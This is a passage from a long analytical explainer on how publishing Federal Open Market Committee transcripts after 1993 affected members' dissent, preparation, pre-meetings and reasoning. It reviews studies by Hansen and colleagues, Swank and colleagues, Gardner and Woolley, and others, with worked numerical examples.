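Hansen and colleagues first compared meetings before and after November 1993. They adjusted for each member's usual way of speaking, whether the economy was in recession, policy uncertainty, the length of the meeting and the number of members with doctorates.

| Average change per member | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10%* | +30% |
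| Statements | −10%* | −16% |
| Questions | −3%* | −29% |
| Numbers | +53% | +45% |

*Could be chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The policy discussion became less conversational. Before the change, a typical member made about six statements in it, averaging 49 words each. Afterwards, members made fewer statements, averaging about 75 words each, and asked fewer questions. This looks like a move towards prepared speeches, much as Mullins had predicted when he warned that people would speak for the record.

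Members quoted more numbers in the policy discussion partly because they spoke for longer. Per word, they quoted only about 11 per cent more. The increase per word was much clearer in the economic discussion, at about 40 per cent. On average, the share of time members spent on the two data topics did not change measurably in either discussion.

Hansen and colleagues do not base their argument on these averages, because the economy and the editing of the transcripts changed in the same years.

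### Comparing newer members with veterans

They relied instead on the prediction that publication should affect newer members most. Suppose a newcomer quoted 8 numbers per meeting before publication and 14 afterwards, while a veteran went from 10 to 12. The newcomer's count rose by 6 and the veteran's by 2. If a change in the economy led both to quote two more numbers, subtracting the veteran's increase from the newcomer's removes that effect and leaves a difference of 4. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

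Hansen and colleagues measured experience as years spent working anywhere in the Federal Reserve system, including before joining the committee. A career inside the Fed gives outsiders evidence of ability, so a member like Donald Kohn, who had worked there for more than 30 years before his appointment in 2002, had less to prove. The measure can be wrong about individuals such as Alan Blinder, who joined in 1994 with no Fed experience but was already a well-known monetary economist. Blinder is not among the 19 people in the main comparison, and the researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between members, which should correct for most such cases.

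They reported results for two members 20 years apart in experience, because members tended to cluster around two experience levels about that far apart. Each figure in the table shows how much more a measure rose or fell for the less experienced member than for the veteran, as a percentage of its average before November 1993.

| Change for the less experienced member, relative to the veteran | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
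|---|---|---|
| Words | +0.5%* | +17%* |
| Statements | −6%* | −34% |
| Questions | −3%* | −52% |
| Numbers | +48% | +78% |
| Time on data topics | +24% | +6%* |
| Concentration on few topics | −5%* | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee (dot product) | −7% | +5.5% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

*Could be chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

In the economic discussion, the less experienced members used many more numbers without talking for longer, and they spent more time on data. They also moved away from the committee's usual mixture of topics. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as newer members raising a wider range of subjects. That is probably right, but the direct measure of breadth changed too little to rule out chance. There is stronger evidence that newer members raised different subjects from their colleagues, which people trying to blend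 in would avoid. This fits the idea that they had found something of their own to report.

In the policy discussion, the same members were more cautious, speaking less often and on fewer topics. They did not say fewer words overall, so their speeches must have been longer. They also sounded more like their colleagues by one measure of similarity, the dot product, but the other two measures showed no clear change. They still used more numbers, which suggests that their extra preparation carried over into this part of the meeting.

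The predicted chance of not dissenting rose by 3.5 per cent, or about 3 percentage points on an average of about 86 per cent. This is a larger change than it first appears, because it equals roughly a fifth of the average chance of dissenting, which was about 14 per cent. However, the same comparison gave no significant result when the researchers used Meade's record of dissent directly.

Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, described the pressure on newer members in the 1980s. Hansen and colleagues quote him as saying that a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tended to oppose the governors more moderately.

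The difference between the two halves of the table makes sense if publication led members to prepare more and also made open disagreement riskier. Extra preparation should show mainly in the economic discussion, and reluctance to disagree mainly in the policy discussion. Timidity alone among newer members would not easily explain both halves, because a timid person would have stuck to familiar subjects in the economic discussion too.

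Another possible explanation is that newer members were writing out more of their remarks in advance. A written speech can easily include more figures, and someone reading from a script is less likely to interrupt or ask a question. Writing a speech is a kind of preparation, and it may force a member to think more carefully. But it takes less work than finding out something new about the economy, and it is hard to tell from the transcripts which of the two a member did.

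### Whose topics others took up

If newer members brought more information but also hid some of their opinions, the other members could have ended up better or worse informed. Hansen and colleagues tried to settle this by measuring members' influence. They reasoned that when a member says something informative, other members will talk about the same topics later. Their method resembles Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it.

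In a committee of a newcomer, a veteran and the Chair, the researchers would compare each person's later remarks with everyone's earlier ones, including that person's own. If the Chair's later remarks scored 0.75 for similarity with the newcomer's earlier remarks, 0.15 with the veteran's and 0.6 with his own, the total would be 1.5. Dividing each score by the total gives shares of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which appear in the last column of this table.

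| Earlier speaker | Share in newcomer's later remarks | Share in veteran's later remarks | Share in Chair's later remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Veteran | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chair | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A person's influence score is the sum of his or her shares, each multiplied by the later speaker's score. Since each score depends on the others, the computer has to find all three together. The newcomer and the Chair each score 0.4, and the veteran scores 0.2. The newcomer's score is 0.4 × 0.4, plus 0.2 × 0.2, plus 0.5 × 0.4, which equals 0.4. The newcomer and the veteran treat each other's topics alike, but the Chair takes up far more of the newcomer's topics than of the veteran's, and the Chair's attention counts for more than the veteran's.

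The researchers also calculated each member's influence on Greenspan alone by multiplying the member's overall score by his or her share in Greenspan's later remarks. In the example, the newcomer's influence on Greenspan is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the veteran's is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

They applied the method within meetings, comparing the economic discussion with the policy discussion that followed, and across meetings, comparing one policy discussion with the next. Former governor Laurence Meyer thought the comparison across meetings important because decisions often took shape over several meetings. "The seeds were sown at one meeting and harvested at the next," he wrote.

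After publication, less experienced members gained influence relative to veterans 20 years their senior. Their influence on the whole committee rose by 2 to 7 per cent within meetings, depending on the similarity formula, and by 1 to 5.5 per cent across meetings. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 2 to 12 per cent across meetings, but the evidence of a rise within meetings was weak. Hansen and colleagues give special weight to the results for Greenspan because of his hold over the committee's decisions.

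Hansen and colleagues conclude that preparation added more information than conformity took away. In a plain-language summary of the paper's 2014 version, they write that publication brought more information to the meeting even though it made the debate more sterile.

### Does taking up a topic show influence?

Two people can talk about the same topic without one influencing the other. Before each meeting, every member received the same staff forecasts, analysis of policy options and survey of regional conditions. A newer member who studied these documents closely might get better at guessing what Greenspan would want to discuss next. That member's influence score would rise even if Greenspan learned nothing from him or her.

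Conformity can also raise the score. Suppose the committee discusses inflation and jobs at every meeting, and a newcomer who used to ask about bank lending starts talking only about inflation and jobs. When the committee discusses those subjects again at the next meeting, the newcomer appears more influential, even though the committee has lost a subject that only the newcomer was raising.

Judging by the published figures, some of the apparent influence across meetings could be conformity. Measured by the dot product, newer members' similarity to the rest of the committee in the policy discussion rose by 5.5 per cent relative to veterans. Their influence on the next policy discussion, measured with the same formula and the same ten topics, also rose by 5.5 per cent. The other two formulas show little increase in similarity and smaller increases in influence.

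The results within meetings are less open to this objection. They start from the economic discussion, where newer members had moved away from the committee's usual topics. If colleagues still talked more about those members' topics later in the day, they may well have learned something from the newer members. But this calculation uses only the four topics that mattered for policy in both discussions, and two of those concern the committee's own policy stance.

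The scores also do not measure whether the committee as a whole became better informed. They are shares of a fixed total (1 in the example), so when newer members gain influence, veterans must lose some. The scores would change in the same way if newer members became more informative or if veterans became less so. To infer a gain for the committee, we have to assume that publication did not make the veterans' contributions much worse. That is plausible, since veterans had less reason to protect their reputations, but the scores cannot be used to test it.

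Greenspan's own score is another reason for caution. Hansen and colleagues rank everyone who served on the committee while he was chairman by influence from one meeting to the next, adjusting for which meetings each person attended. On the adjusted figures for influence over the whole committee, Greenspan ties for last. Yet the committee nearly always adopted his proposals, so the scores do not measure the power to decide interest rates.

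### Do more numbers mean better information?

The evidence for better preparation relies heavily on counting the numbers members cite, which is only a rough guide to how well they prepared. A member who reads out the staff's growth forecast, which everyone in the room already has, adds as many numbers as one who has phoned thirty local firms and reports how many plan to cut jobs, though only the second tells the committee something new. A member worried about reputation has reason to do both, because strangers reading the transcript years later may not know which figures were already in the staff papers.

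The time newer members gave to data topics in the economic discussion is useful supporting evidence because it does not depend on counting digits, but it is sensitive to the topic model. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with another run of the same 40-topic model, the relative increase in that time fell from 24 per cent to almost nothing. The increase in newer members' use of numbers does not depend on the topic model, and their move away from the committee's usual topics was just as clear in the second run. Together, the three findings make a reasonable case that newer members prepared more. They are less informative about whether that preparation improved anyone's judgement of the economy.

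A better test would compare what members said with what happened to the economy afterwards. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) comes close to this. It relates an index of hidden dissent (disagreement that members did not express in their votes) to growth-at-risk, an estimate of how badly economic growth might turn out. It found no relationship in 15-year periods ending before 1994, but a positive one in periods ending between 2005 and 2013. This would fit the view that debate became more informative after publication.

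This evidence is still indirect. The model behind the index was trained on votes cast between 1976 and 2018, so its estimate for any year draws on later information. Many of the later periods also include the financial crisis of 2008, and a severe downturn could strengthen the link between disagreement and bad outcomes even if members were no better prepared. Hansen and colleagues say their findings do not show that monetary policy improved after 1993.

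## The case that debate moves out of the recorded meeting

A transcript covers only what people say in the recorded meeting. If committee members settle their differences beforehand, the meeting will look harmonious even though nobody has given up an opinion. Some of the disagreement missing from the transcripts after 1993 may have moved into private conversations. In that case, the committee lost fewer opinions than the dissent counts suggest, but the public record became a worse guide to how it reached its decisions.

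In 1993, Greenspan told Congress that openness would encourage "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions" and that members would use the meeting itself to announce positions they had already agreed on. Swank and colleagues later developed a theory of why this would happen and compared it with the Fed's record. They define a pre-meeting as any unrecorded conversation in which members exchange views and decide what to say later. It could be a lunch, a few words in a colleague's office or, at an AI company, a private chat.

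### Why members gain by agreeing first

In their three-person model, competent members are always right, the others guess, and outsiders judge members by how well their views match. Suppose outsiders initially give each member a 50 per cent chance of being competent, so that any one member is right 75 per cent of the time. The probability that all three agree, because they are all right (0.75³) or all wrong (0.25³), is about 0.44. The probability that all three agree and a particular member is competent is 0.5 × 0.75², or about 0.28, because the other two must then also be right. Dividing 0.28 by 0.44 gives that member's reputation after a unanimous discussion, which is 64 per cent. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

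| Member's position | Probability | Probability that this happens and the member is competent | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.44 | 0.28 | 64% |
| In a two-to-one majority | 0.38 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Alone against the other two | 0.19 | 0.03 | 17% |

The lone dissenter does badly because a competent member can be outnumbered only if both colleagues have guessed wrong.

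Now suppose that two of the three are governors who can talk privately, and the third is a Reserve Bank president who can't join them. If the governors disagree on the record, the president will side with one of them. Each governor has an even chance of being in the minority, so each can expect a reputation of about 33 per cent, halfway between 50 and 17. If they agree beforehand to say the same thing even when they disagree, the president is equally likely to support or oppose them, and their expected reputation rises to about 57 per cent, halfway between 64 and 50. The president's expected reputation falls. It would have been 50 per cent if the governors had disagreed openly, because the president would have been in the majority, but it is now about 40, halfway between 64 and 17.

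Swank and colleagues assume that the governors keep to their agreement. This is reasonable in their example, because a governor who broke the agreement would fall back to an expected 33 per cent, but it is less certain in more complex settings. In *Is Transparency to no avail?*, Swank and Visser (2007) studied which agreements members would honour in the formal meeting, and found that pre-meetings have less predictable outcomes than formal meetings.

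The governors' gain also depends on outsiders taking the recorded statements at face value. Once outsiders know about pre-meetings, they will give less weight to agreement in the recorded meeting, and governors' reputations will on average be no higher than if they had all spoken honestly. But the pre-meetings will probably continue, because governors who disagree openly will still look worse than those who don't.

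### When a pre-meeting is worse than secrecy

Swank and colleagues compare a secret meeting, a fully open meeting, and an open meeting that follows a private conversation between the governors. They think the last describes the Fed after 1993.

The fully open meeting produces the best decisions. Members who must speak on the record at the same time, without having conferred beforehand, do best by telling the truth, because a member's honest view is more likely than not to match a colleague's. Once they have spoken, the choice of interest rate can no longer affect their reputations, so they have no reason to distort it. But members would rather avoid this situation, and they can do so by holding a pre-meeting.

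How much harm the pre-meeting does depends on how much agreement a change in interest rates should require. Suppose first that the committee should change rates whenever two of its three members privately favour it. Secrecy does no harm in this case, because a decision to change rates is as likely to come from a united committee as a decision to leave them alone, so members can't improve their reputations by choosing one over the other. A pre-meeting does harm, because when the governors disagree, the president's view should decide, but the governors present a joint position and outvote the president. If a change is as likely to be right as wrong, the committee chooses correctly 75 per cent of the time with a pre-meeting and 84 per cent without one. It avoids this loss only if the governors care so little about their reputations that they don't bother with a pre-meeting.

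The comparison is closer if the committee should change rates only when all three members favour it. A secret committee may then change rates with only two in favour, to look united. With a pre-meeting, a president who opposes the change says so on the record and stops it. An unjustified change can pass only when the governors disagree with each other and the president favours it.

But the governors are also more tempted to hide a disagreement and jointly recommend a change. Doing so makes them look better whether or not the change happens, while the damage occurs only if the president agrees to it. As a result, the pre-meeting leads to worse decisions than secrecy when members care moderately about their reputations, and better ones when they care a great deal. If the vote must be unanimous, the pre-meeting can also prevent any change, because a president who suspects that the governors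 are hiding a disagreement may never vote for one.

If the president could also attend the pre-meeting, the whole debate would move there. The committee would then decide as it does when its meetings are secret, and the transcript would record only staged agreement.

In 2006, Swank and two colleagues concluded that openness does not increase welfare if it drives discussion into pre-meetings. Swank and one of those colleagues, Visser, took a milder view in *Is Transparency To No Avail?* (2013). They still found that openness fails to improve accountability when members hold pre-meetings, but they acknowledged that it "might improve the decision".

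### Governors and presidents after 1993

The seven governors work in the same buildings in Washington, while the presidents are spread across the country. If private conversations replaced recorded argument, recorded dissent should have fallen further among governors than among presidents. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) tested this with Meade's data. The presidents' figures below are the committee's totals minus the governors'.

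| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors: voiced dissents | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Presidents: voiced dissents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors: formal dissents | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Presidents: formal dissents | 19 | 11 | −42% |

The pattern fits the theory's prediction, but the numbers are small. If dissents were independent, a gap between the two groups at least as wide as the one observed would arise by chance nearly one time in five for voiced dissents and about one time in eleven for formal dissents. As with the committee's totals, one or two departures could also explain much of the fall.

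Governors account for 12 of the 21 voiced dissents that disappeared. Even if all 12 had moved into private conversations at the Board, the presidents' smaller decline would still need another explanation.

Swank and colleagues also see governors' statements and votes converging, because the number who objected and then voted with the Chair fell from nine to three. But that number fell only because governors objected less often. About half of those who objected voted with the Chair in the earlier period (9 of 17) and slightly more than half in the later one (3 of 5), so this part of the evidence is weak.

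The difference between governors and presidents does hold up in a much larger dataset. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, examined 5,570 policy recommendations by 102 members between 1970 and 2008. They counted a member as disagreeing if the member's preferred interest rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the Chair's proposal. Before November 1993, governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards, their rate fell by about 10 percentage points and the presidents' by about 4. The difference between the two declines is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

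Iaryczower and colleagues explain the gap between governors and presidents without pre-meetings. They estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president, so governors had more reason to conform once outsiders could read the discussion. But their model leaves out private conversations. If governors had settled on a common position the day before, it would probably appear in the model as conformity in the meeting, so the two explanations can't be separated using this study.

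They also found that presidents responded more to their home audiences after 1993. Presidents became more likely to recommend lower interest rates when unemployment in their districts rose relative to the national rate, but this pattern was clear only after 1993. Presidents who want to be seen defending their districts have a reason to keep speaking up that governors don't have. That could explain part of the gap even if no private meetings took place.

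Hansen and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that Greenspan's authority over the Board grew during the 1990s. Governors who deferred to him more would have objected less in private as well as on the record. Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond Fed, wrote that governors' formal dissents virtually disappeared in the late 1990s and that the lack of open disagreement in recent years continued the trend. Because the trend lasted, it is less likely to have depended on a few individuals.

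### What Meyer saw

Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described pre-meetings in his memoir. When Meyer joined the Board, Greenspan would visit each governor separately in the week before an FOMC meeting to explain his view of the economy and which way he was "leaning" on interest rates. Meyer thought the purpose was to make sure the Chairman had the votes for his proposal.

Greenspan later gave up these visits and instead used the Board's Monday meeting, held the day before the FOMC met. According to Meyer, the governors questioned one another freely there, in "a much truer give-and-take" than the next day's prepared presentations. The presidents did not take part. In at least some years, then, the livelier debate took place in a meeting that the FOMC transcripts do not cover.

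Meyer's account is good evidence that pre-meetings took place, but much weaker evidence that publication caused them. He joined the Board three years after the change, so he could not compare the two periods himself. He had heard from others that FOMC presentations used to be more spontaneous, and that members began writing them out so that their remarks would look "coherent and graceful" five years later. He does not say that publication also led to the private visits. A chairman who wants to win a vote has reason to canvass his colleagues whether or not the transcript will be published.

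Governors had also argued privately long before 1993. Swank and colleagues quote Frederick Schultz, a former governor, from a book published in the 1980s: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." The habit that publication supposedly created therefore at least partly existed already. The case depends on whether that habit grew, but nobody in these studies counted private meetings before and after the change. Greenspan's appointment diaries might allow such a count, since his assistant arranged the visits.

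The increase in prepared statements is also some evidence of pre-meetings. Swank and colleagues argue that it favours their theory over Meade and Stasavage's, in which members listen to earlier speakers in the meeting and then agree with them. Members who planned to do that would wait to hear the others, so publication should have made prepared statements rarer. This is a fair objection to Meade and Stasavage's theory, but the increase is weaker evidence of pre-meetings, since a member might write out a speech to sound competent, or might guess Greenspan's position without having spoken to him.

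Greenspan's dominance also fits poorly with a model of three equals. His visits may have been meant more to manage a vote than to hide signs of incompetence. Swank and colleagues accept this difficulty and suggest that he may have wanted "his FOMC" to look like an outstanding committee. Alan Blinder, another former governor, thought the desire for unity could sometimes move even a dominant chairman towards his colleagues. On that view, a private conversation could change the proposal itself, and the transcript would show only the compromise.

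### Open-meeting rules and the test without governors

Hansen and colleagues have two replies to the worry that the real decisions were made outside the recorded meeting, one of them legal. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 aims to make federal bodies decide in public, and sets strict rules for announcing meetings and disclosing information. The act does not bind the FOMC, but the committee follows a similar policy, except that its meetings are closed. Current and former Fed officials told the researchers that the committee took this policy seriously. Members even discussed how to notify the public when they decided to start a meeting a day early.

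These rules make a secret gathering of all nineteen members unlikely. They did much less to prevent Greenspan from visiting governors one at a time, which Hansen and colleagues accept he did. A rule against private meetings of the full committee may even encourage one-to-one conversations, which leave more members out.

Their other reply was to repeat their comparison of newer and veteran members with only Greenspan and the presidents, since the presidents did not attend the Board's private discussions. The table shows how much more each measure changed for a member with 20 years less experience.

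| Change for the less experienced member, relative to the veteran | Governors included | Governors dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: numbers | +48% | +61% |
| Economic discussion: time on data topics | +24% | +18%* |
| Economic discussion: similarity to the committee (dot product) | −7% | −1%* |
| Policy discussion: statements | −34% | −60% |
| Policy discussion: questions | −52% | −81% |
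| Policy discussion: numbers | +78% | +189% |
| Policy discussion: predicted chance of not dissenting | +3.5% | +4% |
| Influence on the next policy discussion (dot product) | +5.5% | +9% |

*Could be chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Most of the results become stronger, including those for influence and for caution in the policy discussion. Two findings from the economic discussion become weaker. The extra time that newer members spent on data topics shrinks and could now be due to chance, and their move away from the committee's usual topics almost disappears. That move was some of the better evidence that newer members had found something of their own to report, and it seems to have depended heavily on the governors.

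The test shows that private talks among governors did not create the main differences between newer and veteran members, because those differences appear among people who took no part in the talks. It can't show whether such talks became more common after 1993, because it excludes the people who would have held them.

The stronger results are even compatible with more frequent pre-meetings. If Greenspan consulted all the governors beforehand, the recorded behaviour of new and veteran governors would tend to change together. Including governors would then shrink the measured gap between newer and veteran members, and dropping them would widen it. Hansen and colleagues suggest instead that presidents respond more strongly to career concerns, perhaps because they answer to their own boards of directors as well as to Washington. This is in tension with Iaryczower and colleagues' estimate that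 governors care more about reputation. If Hansen and colleagues are right, reputation alone is a weaker explanation for why governors' dissent fell further than presidents', and it is more plausible that pre-meetings contributed.

Pre-meetings could also affect presidents who never attended one. A new president who arrives to find Greenspan and the governors already united has more reason to keep quiet than one who hears them argue. Some of the caution that Hansen and colleagues measured among newer presidents could therefore be a response to an agreement the governors reached the day before.

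## The case that the quality of reasoning was largely unharmed

Publication could have changed how often members objected, how they prepared and where they argued without making their arguments any worse. The political scientists Gardner and Woolley (2017) take roughly this view in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*. They studied the transcript of every FOMC meeting from 1978 to 2007 and concluded that publication probably changed some of the ways members talked to one another, but caused no lasting decline in how much they deliberated. They found that the Chair mattered much more than publication did.

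### How Gardner and Woolley measured reasoning

They define deliberation as reasoning about the merits of a policy. Someone argues for or against a proposal and justifies the argument with evidence, an interpretation of evidence or a claim about cause and effect. Others then assess that justification and may offer arguments of their own.

A computer cannot easily recognise such an exchange, so they looked for words that tend to accompany it. They built a dictionary of words and phrases associated with reasoning, drawing partly on writers' guides that list terms for introducing premises and conclusions. ("Because" and "therefore" are typical examples.) For each meeting, they calculated the share of spoken sentences that contained at least one of these terms. Other groups of terms produced similar trends.

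By this measure, members reasoned more after the 1993 change. The share of sentences with a reasoning term averaged 14.3 per cent before it and 18.6 per cent after. But the rise began almost exactly when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, so comparing the two averages partly compares Paul Volcker's committee with Greenspan's.

To separate the two influences, Gardner and Woolley used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They allowed for who chaired the committee, the state of the economy, members' length of service, how evenly members shared the talking and how much they disagreed. They also allowed for whether the committee changed interest rates and whether anyone cast a dissenting vote. After these adjustments, publication had no significant effect on reasoning.

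Holding disagreement constant could have hidden some of the harm to reasoning. The abstract of the full article, *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation*, reports that members used more reasoning terms in meetings where they disagreed more. If publication suppressed disagreement, it might have reduced reasoning as a result, and the regression would not have captured that reduction. Gardner and Woolley therefore repeated the analysis without the measure of disagreement, and the main findings did not change.

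Gardner and Woolley also tested whether publication had reduced disagreement and found no significant effect. Meade and Stasavage had found a reduction, but Gardner and Woolley regard that result as unsettled. They point out that Meade and Stasavage studied a short period, that disagreement with Greenspan was already low and fell only a little, and that new appointments had brought more moderates onto the committee.

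Greenspan had also told Congress that the "forthright give and take" of the meetings would probably disappear. Gardner and Woolley found little sign of this. Members were no less likely to address one another by name, and the speaker changed as often as before. Publication immediately affected members' use of contractions such as "I'm" and "you've", a sign of informal speech, but most of that effect soon wore off.

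The finding about speakers is hard to reconcile with Hansen and colleagues' finding that members made fewer statements and asked fewer questions in the policy discussion. The two studies cover different years, which may explain part of the difference. The policy discussion also accounts for only about a fifth of the words in a meeting, so a change there could barely affect a figure for the whole meeting.

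### What a count of reasoning words can miss

The main result has the same weakness. Suppose the share of sentences with reasoning terms fell from 16 to 12 per cent in the policy discussion and stayed the same everywhere else. If that discussion contains a fifth of the sentences, the share for the whole meeting would fall by less than one percentage point. Gardner and Woolley checked whether reasoning was concentrated in one part of the meeting and found that the midpoint of the sentences with reasoning terms almost matched the midpoint of the meeting, but a modest fall in one discussion would hardly have moved the first midpoint.

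The count also depends on sentence length, because a longer sentence is more likely to include a reasoning term. If one word in every 125 is a reasoning term and the terms are scattered at random, about 15 per cent of 20-word sentences will contain at least one, compared with about 18 per cent of 25-word sentences. If members began reading out longer, written sentences, the count could therefore rise even if they reasoned no more than before.

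Counting the listed terms also cannot distinguish a good reason from a poor one, or a reason to object from a reason to agree. "I support the proposal because the risks have shifted" would probably count as reasoning and "I would wait a month" would not, even though only the second challenges the Chair. A Reserve Bank president who reports that local builders have stopped hiring may give colleagues useful evidence without using any of the terms.

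Even so, these findings are good evidence against Greenspan's more extreme predictions. If the meetings had become as bland as he feared, members should have used far fewer reasoning terms, but they did not. The findings are weaker evidence against a moderate loss, because a real effect can be too small for a regression to distinguish from chance.

### How the meetings came to resemble their summaries

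Two other studies looked at what members said, and both found clearer changes. *How Federal Reserve Discussions Respond to Increased Transparency* (Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg, 2015) compared the transcripts with the summaries that the Fed had always published soon after each meeting. The Fed wrote the summaries for the public, so if members began to speak with the public in mind too, the transcripts and summaries should have become more alike, and after the reform they did.

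The summaries might instead have become more faithful to the meetings, since readers would eventually be able to check them. The three researchers developed a method to tell these explanations apart, and report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* that most of the change came from the meetings. A few words accounted for nearly all of that change. "Growth", "market" and "inflation" had long been common in the summaries, and members now used them more in the meetings, while using "think" much less.

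The researchers also considered whether members had simply replaced words with synonyms. They treated two words as related if each appeared in the other's definition in dictionaries of economics. Most of the change remained after they adjusted for related words, so they concluded that members were expressing different ideas as well as using different words. They suggested that members chose subjects the public cared about, perhaps because they hoped to lead the FOMC one day or earn money from books and speeches.

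If this is right, publication changed what members discussed as well as how they discussed it. The discussion did not necessarily get worse, because a committee that sets interest rates has good reason to talk about growth and inflation. Any loss would come from the subjects members stopped discussing to make room for these, and a reader cannot identify those subjects from a list of words that became more common.

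The decline of "think" is ambiguous evidence of harm. People often say "I think" when they offer an idea they are unsure of, and Mullins had described deliberation as "thinking out loud". But people also say it out of habit, and they tend to leave it out when they write. Egesdal and colleagues are too confident in rejecting the possibility that the transcripts became a different kind of record. They say the history of transcription contradicts it, but staff and members could tidy the transcripts from 1994 onward. Light editing could have removed some uses of "I think", though it would not have added "inflation" to a speech.

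In *FOMC Responses to Calls for Transparency* (2015), Miguel Acosta compared transcripts with minutes over a longer period, from 1976 to 2008. Acosta used latent semantic analysis, which starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each document. A computer compresses this table into fewer dimensions, in which words that tend to appear in the same documents have similar scores. Each document also has a score on every dimension, so the computer can compare documents even when they use different words for the same subject.

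Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the minutes score 3 and 1 while the transcript scores 2 and 2. A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching scores and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. It then divides 8 by both √(3² + 1²) = √10 for the minutes and √(2² + 2²) = √8 for the transcript. The result is about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical mixture.

Acosta treats greater similarity between the minutes and the transcript as greater transparency, because the public can then learn more of what happened from the minutes. Transparency in this sense rose after the Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978, which required the Fed to report on its goals in more detail, and again after the decision to publish transcripts. But similarity can also rise because members start to talk the way the minutes are written. If Egesdal and colleagues are right that the meetings changed more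 than the minutes did, part of the second increase came from members speaking more the way the Fed writes for the public, and the minutes did not become much more revealing.

According to Acosta, the decision also had a drawback. After 1993, members varied less in how far the content of their remarks diverged, which he interprets as conformity. His finding fits Meade and Stasavage's account better than Gardner and Woolley's, although his method, like a topic model, is better at detecting differences of subject than of opinion.

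In later work, Acosta (2023) found that the committee's leadership largely, though not entirely, determined how similar the minutes and transcripts were. This finding is closer to Gardner and Woolley's view of the Chair's importance. Greenspan may therefore have caused some of the convergence that both 2015 studies linked to publication.

### What two insiders remembered

Robert McTeer, president of the Dallas Fed from 1991 to 2004, wrote in a 2014 Forbes column that he thought the decision to publish transcripts had changed the committee's discussions little, if at all, because the five-year delay before publication had seemed so long. He had since read many of the transcripts from his years on the committee, and they sounded much as he remembered the meetings.

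McTeer attended meetings before and after the change, but he was not the kind of member publication should have affected most. He had worked as an economist in the Federal Reserve system long before he joined the committee, as he recalled in a Richmond Fed oral history. He was therefore a veteran by Hansen and colleagues' measure of experience, with relatively little to prove. His rereading shows only that the transcripts match his memory, and they might match it whether or not the debate had changed.

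Ernest Patrikis, who left the Fed in 1998, remembered a much greater change. He wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2015 that "a vigorous, unscripted debate" had become a "choreographed performance", with members reading from scripts. He was arguing against a proposal to audit the Fed, so he had a reason to emphasise the harm that outside scrutiny can do. Both men could be right if members kept making much the same arguments but wrote them out beforehand.

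### What counts as good deliberation

Acosta has described his finding about members in two ways. In his honours thesis (2014), he wrote that publication had led to "a decreasing degree of deliberation", but a year later he called the same result increasing conformity. The difference matters because, by Gardner and Woolley's definition, a committee whose members all discuss the same subjects can still deliberate well if they give reasons.

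Much of the dispute over the transcripts is about what deliberation is for. Someone who thinks members should test one another's arguments will worry about the fall in questions, however many reasons members gave. Gardner and Woolley's own definition of deliberation requires other participants to evaluate an argument once someone has made it, but their count of reasoning terms does not measure this. A meeting would score highly even if nineteen people each read out a well-argued speech and ignored the others.

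In another study, *In Fed meetings, decision making is free*, Gardner and Woolley (2016) judged the committee by how equally its members took part. They found that women spoke less than men for nearly all of their time on the FOMC, though nothing prevented them from speaking. A committee could give good reasons for its views even if some members spoke much less than others, and those who spoke least might have had the most useful things to add.

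A more demanding standard is whether discussion changes anyone's mind. *Does Deliberation Matter in FOMC Monetary Policymaking?* (Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey, 2008) examined the meeting of October 1979, when Volcker led the committee to a new way of managing monetary policy that eventually helped to end high inflation. The vote was unanimous, so counting formal dissents cannot show whether members were persuaded or deferred to a chairman who had made up his mind.

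FOMC members have a reason to defer even when they are not persuaded. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) found in *How Monetary Policy Is Made* that members who dissented had much less influence over policy at later meetings. A member who comes to agree with the Chair in the transcript may therefore have been persuaded or may be protecting that influence, and the wording could be the same in both cases.

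In 1993 Greenspan defended secrecy largely as a way to protect members' freedom to change their minds. Members could lose that freedom and still give as many reasons as before. Hansen and colleagues' influence scores come closest to measuring changes of mind, but they track topics rather than opinions. Researchers would need to know what each member thought on arriving at the meeting to tell whether anyone's opinion changed, and members often did not say.

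## Did publication cause the changes?

The arguments about lost disagreement, better preparation and pre-meetings all depend on publication having changed how members behaved. The timing fits, but the committee's membership, the economy and the Fed's practices changed in the same years. Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans to separate the effect of publication from these other changes. Their comparison rules out many other explanations, but some of their findings are much more robust to further checks than others.

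### What else changed around 1993

Six other changes could have altered the debate, or the record of it, even if members had never thought about future readers. Each could also have affected newer members differently from veterans.

| Change | Likely effect | Why it might differ for newer members |
|---|---|---|
| Same-day announcement of rate changes, from February 1994 | More pressure to look united | They may have been less willing to spoil a united front |
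| President Clinton's academic appointees, mainly from 1994 | More technical debate | They may have felt more need to keep up |
| Greenspan's growing authority | Less disagreement, especially among governors | They may have deferred to him more readily |
| Recovery from the 1990–91 recession | Fewer urgent exchanges, different topics | They had fewer past recessions to draw on |
| The Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates, from 1993 | More numbers, narrower topics | They may have adopted it sooner |
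| Light editing of transcripts, from 1994 | Fewer short interjections | They may have interjected more often to begin with |

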